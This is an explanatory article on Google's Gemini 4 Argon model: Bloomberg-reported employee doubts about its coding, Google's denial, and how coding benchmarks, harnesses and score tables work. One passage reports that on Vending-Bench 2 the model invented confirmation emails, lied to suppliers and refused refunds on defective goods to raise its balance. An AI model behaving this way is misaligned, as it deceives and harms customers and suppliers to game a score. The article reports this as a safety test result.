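# Google employees' doubts about Gemini 4 Argon's coding, and what its benchmark scores measure

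## Gemini 4 Argon and Google's position in AI coding before its release

Gemini 4 Argon is the flagship large language model of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Google announced it on 30 September 2026 and published leading scores on several tests of coding and office work. Bloomberg reported the same day that some Google employees found the model weaker at real programming than those scores suggest, and Google told Bloomberg that this was inaccurate (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Developers and subscribers got access on 13 October.

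A flagship is a company's most capable model, the one it wants people to compare with its rivals' best. In the announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon*, Koray Kavukcuoglu (2026), who runs the laboratory, presents the model as a "frontier model for real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense". "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most advanced models. Real-world coding comes first in that list, so the employees' doubts concerned what Google most wanted to sell. Google built Argon for long jobs with many steps, and a single answer can run to a million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, or about 750,000 English words.

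Google released the model in stages. The first outside users were cybersecurity specialists in the Fairwind Program, which *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model* (Kitson, 2026) describes as a limited-access initiative of Google DeepMind and Google Cloud. Google also took part in the US government's voluntary process for examining models before release. Paying customers were next, though *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) found no confirmed date for them. As a result, very few people outside Google could check the scores or the complaints for thirteen days.

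On 13 October, in a second post headed *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. According to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), developers and businesses could call the model from their own software, and Pro and Ultra subscribers could use it in the Gemini app and in Search, but only Ultra subscribers could use it in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Developers paid $2 per million tokens sent to the model and $10 per million tokens it produced, and both prices were due to double after 30 November.

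Some Google employees thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable were improving faster than Gemini, according to the Bloomberg report that The Star reprinted as *Google grapples with employee scepticism about new Gemini 4* (2026). Google compared Argon's scores with those of Astra, a frontier model, and reported that Argon beat it on several benchmarks. Fable is the most capable Claude model on general sale, and Opus is the one Anthropic recommends for most coding.

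### How a coding agent works, and how a benchmark grades it

Suppose an online shop has a bug that gives customers 10 percent off twice if they enter the discount code SAVE10 twice. A developer asks a language model to fix it. By itself, the model can only produce text, so it cannot open the shop's files or test a repair. The software around the model, called the *harness*, lets it do both. The harness sends the model the developer's request and a list of tools, such as searching the code, reading a file, changing lines and running a command.

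The model responds with a request to search for the word "discount", and the harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then requests the file that handles checkout, finds the function that subtracts the discount every time a customer presses the button, and rewrites it to check first whether the order already has that discount code. When the harness runs the shop's existing tests at the model's request, one fails because the refund page relied on the old behavior. The model uses the error message to fix the refund page, reruns the tests, and stops when they pass. A model that works through a code base in this way is called a *coding agent*.

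The same model can score differently in different harnesses. A harness that cut the agent off after five steps would have ended the job with the refund page broken, and one without a tool for running commands would have left the model unable to find out that the page was broken. Google's own harness is part of Antigravity, and its use extends well beyond programmers. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Logan Kilpatrick of Google described the Antigravity harness as a thread connecting the company's products.

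A *coding benchmark* is a fixed set of programming tasks, graded in a fixed way so that people can compare models. To turn the discount bug into a task, the benchmark's builders save a copy of the shop's code from before the repair, write a description of the problem, and hold back some tests that the agent never sees. One hidden test checks that entering SAVE10 twice takes 10 percent off only once. It fails on the faulty code and must pass after the repair. Other tests, such as one checking that two different codes both count, already pass and must keep passing. The agent works in its harness until it stops, and then a grading program runs the hidden tests on the resulting code. The task counts as correct if every test passes, but if any test fails, the whole task usually counts as wrong, even if the agent came close.

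The *pass rate* is the share of tasks that the model gets right. An agent that solves 130 of 200 tasks has a pass rate of 65 percent. Benchmarks differ in the details, and some use human or AI graders in place of hidden tests, but many coding scores come from a version of this procedure. It is inexpensive to run, repeatable and hard to dispute, but it measures only whether the code passes the tests. An agent that repaired the shop with three clear lines would get the same mark as one that pasted in a second copy of the whole checkout file, provided both passed. The developer who has to maintain the shop next year would strongly prefer the first repair, so a model can have a high pass rate and still disappoint programmers.

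### From Gemini 3 to the model that never came out

Before Argon, Google last had a clear lead in November 2025, when it released Gemini 3. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, a Fortune article on DeepMind's year, that the model beat all its rivals and led OpenAI to declare a "code red", an internal emergency. Micah Hill-Smith, who heads the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google had the smartest model in the world "for a brief moment". New versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models soon put Google behind again, as Cai (2026) reported for Reuters in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*.

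Google then went almost eight months without releasing a new top-tier model. It publishes a model card, a short description of a model and its testing, for each release, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists the dates. The card for Gemini 3 Pro is dated 18 November 2025, and the one for Gemini 3.1 Pro is dated 19 February 2026. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2026) described that model as Google's most advanced for complex tasks. The next card for a model of that rank was Argon's, on 13 October. In the months between, Google released several Flash models, which are smaller and cheaper: 3.5 Flash in May, 3.6 in July, 3.7 in August and 3.8 in September.

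Those were bad months to be weak at coding, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, had become the basis of products for people who do not program. Nolan gives the example of Anthropic's Cowork, which uses Claude Code's technology to organize files and draft documents. The loop that repairs a checkout page can also tidy a folder or fill in a spreadsheet, so a company behind on coding agents was likely to fall behind in many other areas.

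The first reports of worry inside Google were about its AI coding tools. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that Google's leaders were anxious about falling behind while Anthropic sold businesses more effective and more popular tools, and that Google was trying to bring some of its scattered coding projects together. Bloomberg Law carried the article as *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026). That month, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees at a meeting that DeepMind had to move faster, according to one of Cai's sources.

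At its annual developer conference in May, Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro as its next flagship and promised it for June. It missed that date and a second one in mid-July. Bloomberg then reported, citing ten current and former employees, that the model was months late because it had fallen short of Google's internal goals in coding. The Next Web's *Google's next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule* recounts that report in some detail. In late June, Google had changed Gemini's training data to try to improve its coding, and one of Bloomberg's sources called the results disappointing.

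Bloomberg's sources also described ways Google was hindering its own work on AI coding. Google Cloud, DeepMind and the Android team were building competing AI coding tools for developers. Some engineers believed people still had to write the important code for it to meet Google's standards, although Google had said at its latest Cloud conference that AI now generated 75 percent of the company's code. Engineers who wanted to use AI often ran into limits on computing power. Only the teams doing the most advanced research had permission to use Anthropic's Claude. This restriction matters for judging employees' later opinions of Gemini, because an opinion is more informative if the employee has also worked with a rival model.

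Google had begun to respond before the July report appeared. Kavukcuoglu was working to unite the internal coding tools, most of which the company had by then gathered under Antigravity, and DeepMind had formed a new coding team under the research engineer Sebastian Borgeaud. Google conceded little in public. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was "shipping quickly across a wide range of models" and was testing the upgraded Pro with partners, a statement that addressed the criticism about slowness but not the criticism about code.

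Customers using the Flash model disagreed about it. Rodrigo Davies, a product manager at the design company Figma, praised its mix of speed and quality in Figma's AI assistant. Freddy Vega, who runs the education company Platzi, found the model slower and more expensive than its predecessor and far less capable than its competitors, and his team switched to Anthropic.

The employees who spoke to reporters about why Google had fallen behind mostly blamed its neglect of coding. A DeepMind employee who had worked on training models told Axios that Google had not made coding agents a priority while it rushed to defend its search business against ChatGPT (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*). Three DeepMind engineers likewise told Nolan that neglect of coding had delayed 3.5 Pro. One of them dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, before Gemini 3 came out, and said that Google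 "dropped the ball a little bit". If that is right, the weakness already existed while Google led the rankings. Google disputed the Axios article's separate claim that low morale was causing the shortfalls in its models.

All of these people spoke anonymously, and some may have spoken to more than one newsroom, so the agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than it seems. Two other pieces of evidence do not depend on them. A Google spokesperson acknowledged to Nolan in August that the company needed to improve in coding and agents, and said that its teams were concentrating on both. Hill-Smith, whose company runs its own tests, said that Google's models lagged significantly on benchmarks for coding agents. His comparison covered only the models Google had released, the strongest of which was then Gemini 3.6 Flash, because nobody outside Google and its partners had used 3.5 Pro. Still,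 companies seldom admit to a weakness in the skill they compete over most, and by the summer of 2026 few people disputed that Google was behind in coding.

On 5 August Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, became its chair, and Kavukcuoglu took over the daily running of the laboratory, reporting directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kavukcuoglu had already overseen the development of Gemini for more than a year, according to five of Cai's sources, so the change gave him more authority over the laboratory but did not change who oversaw Gemini. One engineer told Nolan that the trouble with the models might have hastened the change. Two other people told Cai that Google had delayed the flagship model by two months after internal tests showed that it still trailed its rivals in coding and other areas. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about the restructuring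 and its staff's concerns.

Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro. In August it told Nolan that the model was in testing and that work on the next generation was under way. By the end of September it had abandoned the model, according to Bloomberg's report on Argon, as relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *谷歌终于推出旗舰AI模型 但实战性能却遭员工质疑* (2026). *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑*, a second Chinese account of the same report, by 鲍, adds that Google did so because the model had failed to meet internal goals.

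This history makes the complaints about Argon easier to believe, although Gemini 3.5 Pro fell short in Google's own testing, while Argon did well in testing and still disappointed some of the people who used it. Google's recent decision to withhold 3.5 Pro for weak coding counts slightly in Argon's favor, because it showed that the company was willing to delay a flagship model. But by then Google had missed several dates and had not released a new top model since February, so it must have been under considerable pressure to release something.

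## What the employees said and how Google answered

Julia Love and Davey Alba reported the employees' doubts for Bloomberg on 30 September, under the headline "Google Grapples With Employee Skepticism About New Gemini Model". The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, reprinted a later version with "Gemini 4" in the headline. The insiders who judged the model asked Bloomberg not to name them. The table lists their claims, as 凤凰网 and 鲍 relayed them, and how many people made each one.

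| Claim about Gemini 4 | Who made it |
|---|---|
| It does well on benchmarks but less well when employees use it for real work | Several people, number not given |
| It has trouble with some coding tasks | Several people, number not given |
| It is weak at front-end design | One person |
| It seems to suffer from benchmaxxing | Two people |
| Fable and Astra are improving faster, and Gemini 4 will trail them in some areas even at its best | Some employees |
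| It is strong at tasks involving video and competitive in security | One person |
| It has caught up with the leading laboratories | Other employees |
| Google's staff broadly agree that it is at the frontier, and it copes with messy, real coding tasks | One employee who knows how Google develops its models |

### The doubts about coding

凤凰网 describes the people who found the model weaker in real work as having direct knowledge of the matter, while 鲍 writes of insiders who had permission to use the model themselves. Some of this testimony may be second-hand, since a manager can have direct knowledge that a team's trial of the model went badly without having used it.

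The employees' claim about coding is modest. *Google Is Already Having Problems With Its Latest AI Model* (Wright, 2026) quotes Bloomberg as saying that the model struggled with "certain coding tasks". A model could be excellent at fixing bugs in old code and poor at moving a large program to a new database, so its admirers and critics could both be right. To judge how serious the trouble was, we would need to know which tasks caused it, how often the model failed at them, and whether Fable or Astra did better on the same tasks. The accounts of Bloomberg's report give no example with these details.

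The most specific complaint comes from one person and is about *front-end design*, which means building the part of an app or website that people see and use. This complaint is consistent with good scores. In the online shop with the faulty discount code, a hidden test can check that the customer pays the right price, but it won't detect that the "Pay" button is pale gray on white, so a model could pass every such test and still produce pages a designer would have to redo.

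Two people who knew Gemini 4 told Bloomberg that it seemed to suffer from *benchmaxxing*, slang for developing a model to score well on known benchmarks at the expense of usefulness elsewhere. This claim needs more evidence than the others because it is about the cause of the weakness. An engineer can see that a page looks bad, but would have to know what Google's researchers trained the model on, and what they were aiming at, to blame a focus on tests. Bloomberg's two sources may have known this, since some insiders evidently had technical knowledge. 鲍 also relays a claim that the model is very large and therefore probably expensive to run, which a person could not learn just by using it. Still, the two sources said only that the model seemed to have this problem, and something else could explain good scores alongside disappointing work, such as a harness that suited the model badly. Edwin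 Chen, the founder of the startup Surge AI, criticized benchmaxxing in the same article, but he was not one of its Google insiders.

The belief that Fable and Astra were improving faster than Gemini is partly a forecast and partly a comparison. In July, only Google's most advanced research teams could use Claude at work, so employees who ranked Gemini 4 below Fable may have belonged to those teams, used Claude outside work, or relied on published results and what colleagues told them.

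One insider praised the model's work with video, such as extracting metadata (descriptive information about a recording), and thought it competitive in security and cyber defense. Neither 凤凰网 nor 鲍 makes clear whether this person was also one of the critics. If so, the praise makes the criticism more credible, because someone who only wanted to damage the launch would have had no reason to offer it.

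### The employees who disagreed, and the company's reply

Love and Alba described a "spectrum of opinion inside Google", some of it favorable. Some employees thought the new model had caught up with those of the leading laboratories. One of them, who was familiar with the development of Google's models, told Bloomberg that people at the company broadly agreed that Gemini 4 was at the frontier. This employee said that Google had tested its models rigorously, and denied that they performed poorly on messy, real coding tasks.

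That last denial is the only point on which the two groups directly contradict each other. "At the frontier" usually describes a model's overall standing, and a model can be among the best overall and still have trouble with certain tasks. The claim of broad agreement is harder to accept, because it is one person's impression of what thousands of colleagues think, and Bloomberg had already found employees who did not share it. It might still be roughly true if the doubters were a small minority, or if this employee was thinking mainly of the people who develop the model.

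Google told Bloomberg that claims of Gemini 4 performing poorly in coding and other areas were inaccurate. It referred the reporters to comments Kavukcuoglu had made a week earlier, on Wednesday 23 September, at the AI Agenda Live Summit. The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*, an article by the event's host, covers his appearance, where he also announced that the release was close. According to 凤凰网, he said there that the model's performance encouraged him, that he trusted his team completely, and that he had no doubt about Google's place at the frontier.

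The head of the laboratory made these remarks before Bloomberg published its report, so they cannot answer it. They do not mention front-end design or the difference between test results and daily work, and his trust in the team is not evidence about what it has built. The remarks are useful as a record of what he believed a week before the launch, but they are a weak rebuttal. Google's decision to rely on them suggests that it did not want to discuss specifics.

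Google also told Bloomberg that its AI products, including the business version of Gemini, the Gemini app and AI Mode in Search, had continued to grow although it had released no new Pro model since February. 凤凰网 adds that the app and AI Mode each had more than a billion users. These figures concern the company's commercial health and have no bearing on the employees' complaint, because most people who use Search have no view on whether the model behind it writes good code.

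Google gave a better reply in its launch announcement, where Kavukcuoglu wrote of "thousands of Googlers highlighting the model's strengths in specialized coding tasks", as well as in research and writing. He was now addressing employees' opinions of Argon's coding, and he gave a rough number. His statement and Bloomberg's report can both be true, since thousands of people can praise a model while hundreds of others complain about it, but Wright found the contrast awkward for Google. Kavukcuoglu did not say how many employees had tried Argon, how Google had collected their opinions or what the critics among them had written. The only coding he mentioned was "specialized", which leaves room for doubt about ordinary coding.

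### Whether the report or the launch came first

Accounts of the share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company, disagree about the order of events on 30 September. 鲍 wrote that the shares lost much of their after-hours gain when news of the doubts came out, which would place Bloomberg's report after the launch. According to 凤凰网, the shares gave up the day's gains late in regular trading, after Bloomberg reported the doubts, and then rose about 1.7 percent after hours, once Google had released the model. Wright wrote that Bloomberg's report and Google's announcement on X came "around the same time".

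Bloomberg very probably published its report before Google posted its announcement on X. Regular trading in New York ends at 4 p.m., and the post's ID number, which encodes the time of posting, corresponds to about 4:03 p.m. If Bloomberg's report caused the shares to fall during regular trading, it was already public when Google posted.

Two more details suggest that Love and Alba wrote their article before the launch and then updated it. The article's address on Bloomberg's website contains the words "new Gemini model" but not "Gemini 4". 凤凰网's account opens with the release but later describes the version that some employees thought had caught up as not yet released. Bloomberg Adria's *Google se suočava sa skepticizmom zaposlenih zbog novog Geminija 4* (2026), a Serbian translation under the same two bylines, begins like the updated version, with the rollout in its first sentence and the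 doubts after it.

Google may have published its announcement on its own blog shortly before it posted on X. 鲍's account could also be correct but incomplete, because the shares may have lost the day's gains on the first version of the report, risen on the launch, and slipped again as more investors read the second version.

The employees had formed their opinions before Google published its scores, so they were not reacting to the announcement. They must have known at least some of the results from inside the company. Google may have pointed to a week-old conference appearance because the reporters asked for comment before the launch, when its own announcement was not yet public.

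The shares did not recover much in the following days. Moadel (2026), in *Alphabet Slips After Gemini 4 Argon Launch as Tech Sector Rises*, reported that Alphabet was down on 1 October while other technology shares gained. wallstreetONLINE's *Alphabet* (2026) reported on 2 October that the launch had still not lifted the stock. Alphabet had fallen by more than 3 percent after Bloomberg's July report of missed coding goals, according to The Next Web. These movements are not evidence about the quality of Argon's code, because hardly any of the people trading Alphabet shares could have used the model, and they were also weighing its cost and the company's spending. The prices do show that investors considered doubts from inside Google worth acting on, which gave the company a reason to deny them quickly.

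### One set of interviews, many articles

Within two days the story had appeared on news sites in several languages, but this coverage did not independently confirm it. The Star and Bloomberg Adria republished Love and Alba's article. 凤凰网 and 鲍 summarized it in Chinese and named no Google insiders of their own. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026), on the technology site 9to5Google, also attributed the doubts to Bloomberg. Wright asked Google for comment and got no immediate answer, but relied on Bloomberg for what the employees had said.

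Writers who repeated Bloomberg's claims changed them slightly. Bloomberg reported trouble with some coding tasks, which 鲍 describes as an obvious weakness in coding. In the opening summary, 鲍 also writes that the industry blames over-optimization, whereas Bloomberg cited two people who thought the model seemed affected by it. Wright writes in the headline that Google is "already having problems" with the model, while Schoon puts the company's defense first. Readers who saw only one headline would get a different impression of how bad the news was depending on which one they saw, although all the articles are based on the same interviews.

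Wright did add one piece of independent evidence, on a different subject. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI models for safety, had run Argon on Vending-Bench 2, in which a model manages a simulated vending machine business and is scored on its final bank balance. Argon came third, behind OpenAI's Astra and GPT-6 Sol, a result Andon Labs called "a huge leap for Google". It had earned part of the money by inventing confirmation emails, lying to suppliers and refusing to refund customers who had bought defective goods. Argon's reasoning on one refund request was that it should ignore the customer because paying would lower its balance.

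The test involves no programming, so it neither supports nor undermines the complaints about code. But it clearly shows that a high score can hide conduct a real business owner would not accept. The evidence for this is much better than for anything in Bloomberg's report, because Andon Labs named itself and the benchmark and published a screenshot of the model's reasoning.

### How far to trust the insiders

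The employees had a large advantage over other commentators on 30 September, because they could use the model in their paid work. They also had little to gain by criticizing it to reporters on the day of its launch, and they risked their jobs and, if they owned Alphabet shares, some money. People sometimes make false statements that hurt their own interests, but less often than ones that serve them.

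Bloomberg's earlier reporting also counts in their favor, because what insiders told it about Google's coding in April, in the article that Bloomberg Law carried, and again in July largely proved correct. If Love and Alba went back to the same people in September, those sources had been right before, but they were also already inclined to think badly of Gemini, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

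Quotes from a few critics tell readers little about how common a problem is. Suppose 1,000 Google engineers had tried Argon and 950 liked it. A reporter with good contacts could still find five of the 50 who did not. If 950 had disliked it, the reporter could have found five just as easily, and the article might have read much the same. Bloomberg's report is therefore good evidence that some informed people were disappointed, but poor evidence that most were. The reporters reduced this problem by including employees who disagreed, which suggests they weren't looking only for complaints.

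Unhappy employees were also probably easier to find at Google than at most companies. In July, half a dozen current and former DeepMind employees told Axios that poor morale was contributing to late releases. Some of the reasons had nothing to do with how well Gemini wrote code. 凤凰网's *谷歌旗舰大模型难产背后：军方合作引员工不满，内部感叹“已落后”* (2026), a summary of the Axios article, describes anger about an April agreement that let the US military use Google's technology. Several employees had said publicly that they resigned over it, and one of them, the research scientist Alex Turner, spoke to Axios under his own name. Others attributed employees' weariness to always feeling a step behind competitors. Google replied that fewer of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90 percent of the people it offered AI jobs accepted.

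Mockery of the company's AI was also common. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes an internal message board where staff posted jokes about Google's AI products, one of which quickly collected more than 100 approving votes. An employee estimated that colleagues had posted between several hundred and several thousand such memes in a year, and said the number rose whenever Google announced a product or updated a model. It is therefore not surprising that some employees were skeptical on launch day. Their grievances may explain why they were willing to talk, but their criticisms could still be correct.

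The employee who estimated the number of memes also told 404 Media that they multiplied when "Jetski breaks down or something". Jetski is Google's internal AI coding tool. When a coding tool crashes halfway through a repair, the engineer has a bad experience with Gemini, but the fault may lie in the harness, the software around the model. In the accounts of Bloomberg's report, its sources did not specify which harness they had used. Outside customers who ran Argon in another harness might not have the same trouble, or they might have trouble that nobody at Google had seen.

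The critics may not have used the model Google released. Laboratories keep adjusting a model until shortly before it comes out, and employees often try several versions along the way, so the critics may have been describing one that was weeks old. That could explain some of the disagreement inside Google, if the employees who thought the company had caught up were judging a newer version than those who did not. This is a guess, since Bloomberg's sources did not say which version the critics had used.

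### The same test for the denial

Google's answer had real advantages over the accounts of a few anonymous employees. The company knew more about Argon than any one employee did. It knew which version it was releasing, had the results of all its internal tests, and could have compared the opinions of everyone who had tried the model. It also answered on the record, so customers could hold it to its statement once they had the model.

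Google also had a far greater interest in the answer. It was about to launch a flagship it had promised for months, with coding as the first selling point, and it could hardly have agreed that the model disappointed its own engineers. Kavukcuoglu had overseen Gemini's development, so his confidence was partly confidence in his own work. The employee who defended the model to Bloomberg was anonymous, like the critics, and gave no more detail than they did. Being close to the development of Google's models gives this person better information but also a stronger wish for the model to succeed.

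Google's earlier responses make the denial somewhat more credible. The company had avoided the criticism of its models' coding in July and accepted it in August. Its outright denial this time suggests that its internal results had improved. But both sides already agreed on the test results. The employees disputed how much those results meant for daily work, and a company that judged its model mainly by tests could sincerely deny the criticism and still be mistaken.

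Google's denial also does not contradict the narrower complaint. Google denied that Gemini 4 performs poorly in coding. Bloomberg's sources had said that it struggled with certain coding tasks and fell short of its scores in real use, and a model can do both without performing poorly overall. The retellings record no specific answer from Google on front-end design.

Google could have given a much stronger reply. It tracks its engineers' use of AI closely enough to announce what share of its code AI writes, so it could presumably also count how often they kept or discarded Argon's changes and compare those rates with the previous model's. Customers would have learned more from those figures, broken down by type of task, than from either the anonymous complaints or a statement that the complaints were inaccurate.

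## How Google's published coding scores were produced

Argon's critics and defenders inside Google agreed that the model did well on tests. Google published its scores in two tables, one with the announcement on 30 September and one with the public release on 13 October. Each row compares Argon on one benchmark with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Four rows of the October table cover coding. Argon led two of them, but Actu Alt Plus' *Gemini 4 Argon benchmark* (2026) calculated that Argon's average over the four was lower than Opus's and Astra's.

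| Coding benchmark (scores in percent) | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 77.9 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Vibe Code Bench | 91.9 | about 89.8 | 87 to 90.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 62 to 65.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.4 | 58.2 | 66.4 |
| Average | 70.6 | 71.9 | 73.3 |

The approximate entries are calculated from the averages. Astra's four scores must add up to about 287.6, and three of them total 197.8, which leaves about 89.8 for Vibe Code Bench. The same subtraction for Opus leaves about 152.6 for Vibe Code Bench and FrontierSWE combined. Neither Opus score can be higher than the best rival score on that benchmark, which is 90.3 on Vibe Code Bench and 65.5 on FrontierSWE. Fable did not have the top score on any of the four benchmarks.

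Argon led by 3.7 points on DeepSWE and 1.6 on Vibe Code Bench, but trailed by 10.5 on FrontierSWE and 9 on Terminal-Bench. Google's claim to lead in coding therefore depended mostly on DeepSWE, where it announced a record. The coding scores that 凤凰网 reported from the September table match the October ones, so Google had no better coding results to show when it opened the model to the public. Argon did much better at office work, scoring 19.6 percent on a legal test from Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, while its best rival scored 6.7.

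The totals alone give a more favorable impression. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), a machine-written audit of Google's claims, counted 19 rows in the October table. Argon led outright on 13, tied on one and trailed on five. The count needs checking, because a language model read the table from an image and the audit lists Claude Opus 5, a competitor's model, as its judge.

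Two other counts support the audit's. Actu Alt Plus puts Argon first in 14 of 19 rows, which matches the audit if the tie counts as a win. 凤凰网 counted 18 rows in September, with Argon first on 12, tied with Astra on one, and behind on five. The totals agree if Google added one row in October and Argon won it. A minor claim in the audit is inconsistent. It says Mashable counted 18 results with 14 top scores and agreed about the five rows where Argon is behind, but 14 and 5 make 19.

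At least three of the five rows that Argon lost involve programming or command-line work: FrontierSWE, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench Science. Actu Alt Plus lists the last of these under science, and Argon scored 57.6 percent on it against Astra's 68.1.

### What the benchmarks ask a model to do

DeepSWE tests whether an agent can add something substantial to an existing program. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* quotes one of its tasks, which involves a small programming language called ABS. In ABS, value[2:8] already takes a stretch of a list. The agent must add support for a third number, so that value[2:8:2] takes every second item in the stretch. The agent gets a brief request and the project's code, and has to work out which files to change. Many different solutions would be acceptable. People wrote both the problems and the tests that grade the solutions.

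According to its launch post, DeepSWE draws on 91 projects in five programming languages. Its requests are about half as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, an older test, but its solutions need 5.5 times as much code. The tasks were new when the benchmark came out because its makers did not adapt them from changes programmers had already made to the projects.

Google used version 1.1, which keeps the tasks of the first version but grades them more strictly. The agent has to commit its work (save it to the project's official history), and the grader tests only the committed code on a clean machine. If a solution depends on a library that the agent installed by hand, it will run on the agent's machine but fail on the clean one, as it would for a colleague who downloaded the code. According to the DeepSWE (2026) post on the new version, its makers also removed some unreliable tests and stopped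 changes in outside libraries from affecting results. Pass rates and the order of the models changed little.

Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a test with much longer jobs, made up of 34 tasks with a budget of 20 hours each. In one, the agent rewrites git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code, in the programming language Zig. In another, it decodes speech from recordings of brain activity. Other tasks involve making software faster, reasoning about images and doing AI research. Google built Argon for long jobs with many steps, but the model trailed by the widest margin on FrontierSWE, the coding test with the longest jobs.

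Terminal-Bench gives an agent tasks to complete at a command line. According to Epoch AI, each task consists of an instruction, a prepared computer environment and a script that tests the result. Epoch AI's description covers an earlier version than the 4.0 in Google's table. In one example, the agent receives measurements from graphene, a form of carbon, and must fit curves to two peaks in the data and save the results in a file with a set format. A script can check the numbers in that file without analyzing the program that produced them, which is reasonable for a program that a developer might use once and discard.

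Vibe Code Bench takes its name from "vibe coding", slang for describing a program to a model and accepting the result with little or no reading of the code. 凤凰网 describes the benchmark as a test of turning ordinary language into code and building applications, so the agent starts from a description of what a user wants. In DeepSWE, it starts from a program that other people wrote. All the leading models did well on Vibe Code Bench, with Argon at 91.9 percent and a rival at 90.3, which left little room for any model to stand out.

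Google's table also includes CWE-bench v1, which measures whether a model can find and fix security vulnerabilities in code. Argon and Astra tied on it at 68 percent. This result is consistent with the account of the one insider who told Bloomberg that Argon was competitive in security.

### Who ran the scores, and with what settings

According to The Stochastic Parrot's audit, Google ran Argon's tests for ten of the table's 19 rows. The other nine figures would then come from outside Google, for example from the companies that run the benchmarks. The figure of ten depends on this audit alone, because the other two counts of the table don't cover who ran the tests. This matters for the coding rows because whoever runs a test also chooses the harness, the settings and the number of attempts.

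Google usually explains how it produced the scores in a note that accompanies each model. Its *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May, says that the Gemini scores are "pass@1" unless marked otherwise, meaning the pass rate when the model gets one attempt at each task. For these single-attempt scores, Google did not let the model produce several answers and vote on the best, or work on a task in several parallel copies. It repeated smaller benchmarks and averaged the results. It took most scores for competing models from their makers' published results. If Google treated Argon the same way, much of the table compares Google's own measurements with OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

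Google and its rivals all have reasons to present their own models well. 凤凰网 notes that people quickly questioned OpenAI's report that Astra had scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. If two companies both exaggerated their own models' scores, the errors would partly cancel in a comparison. They would cancel fully only if both companies exaggerated by the same amount, which nobody can tell from the table.

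The scores give some evidence of how many attempts each model made at each task. DeepSWE had 113 tasks in June, and Argon's 77.9 percent equals 88 of them. A single attempt at each task could produce that score, but so could an average over several attempts. Opus's 74.2 percent and Astra's 74.1 percent match no whole number of tasks, since 83 correct answers would give 73.5 percent and 84 would give 74.3. These scores must therefore be averages over repeated attempts, unless whoever ran them used a slightly different set of tasks. On FrontierSWE, Argon's 55.0 percent would be 18.7 tasks out of 34, so that score must involve either repeated attempts or partial credit for unfinished work.

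The *reasoning setting* controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. A higher setting usually costs more and gives better results. Artificial Analysis (2026), in its launch-day article *Gemini 4 Argon*, tested Argon at "high", the top setting Google offered, and Astra at "max". Each company decides how much computing its labels stand for, so they are not a common scale. Comparing every model at its top setting is sensible, and Google had followed this policy before. Google's *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3 Deep Think, from February, used the maximum setting for rivals wherever such results existed. A programmer who leaves the setting at its default, or lowers it to save money, may get noticeably worse code than the table suggests.

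Harnesses are harder to compare. DeepSWE tests models in mini-swe-agent, a simple harness that is the same for all of them. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), also puts every model in one harness, which has a command line and no special tools. CAIS considers this fairer than letting each developer use its own. A common harness is best for finding out which model is better with the same tools. But few people write software in a bare research harness. They use products such as Antigravity, Codex or Claude Code, and a model may do better in the tools its developer trained it to use.

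The dates make it more plausible that the critics had tried an earlier version of Argon than the one Google scored. FrontierSWE v2 dates from September, so Argon's score on it was at most a few weeks old when Google published the score. According to 凤凰网, Kavukcuoglu said a week before the announcement that Gemini 4 was in post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. This is also the stage at which developers can most easily tune a model toward a particular kind of task.

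Google compared Argon with only three other models. It left out OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic places below Opus but which came within two points of Argon on the Vals Index, according to The Stochastic Parrot. The reason may be that companies tend to compare models of the same rank. In August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card compared that smaller model with Claude Sonnet 5. But a developer choosing a coding model will consider any that is good enough and cheap enough, whatever its rank. Google did include Opus, which had the best coding average in the table, and published five rows in which Argon lost, which suggests it wasn't only trying to flatter its model.

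### How much of a lead could be luck

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks its makers could have written. A model that scores 80 percent on one set of tasks might score 78 or 82 on another set of the same kind and difficulty. *Standard error* measures the typical size of this variation. For a pass rate p on n tasks, with one attempt at each, it is √(p(1−p)/n).

If a model solves 400 tasks on a 500-task benchmark, the size of SWE-bench Verified, its pass rate is 80 percent. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 points. The model's true pass rate over all the tasks of this kind that anyone might write is probably within two standard errors of 80 percent, or between about 76 and 84 percent.

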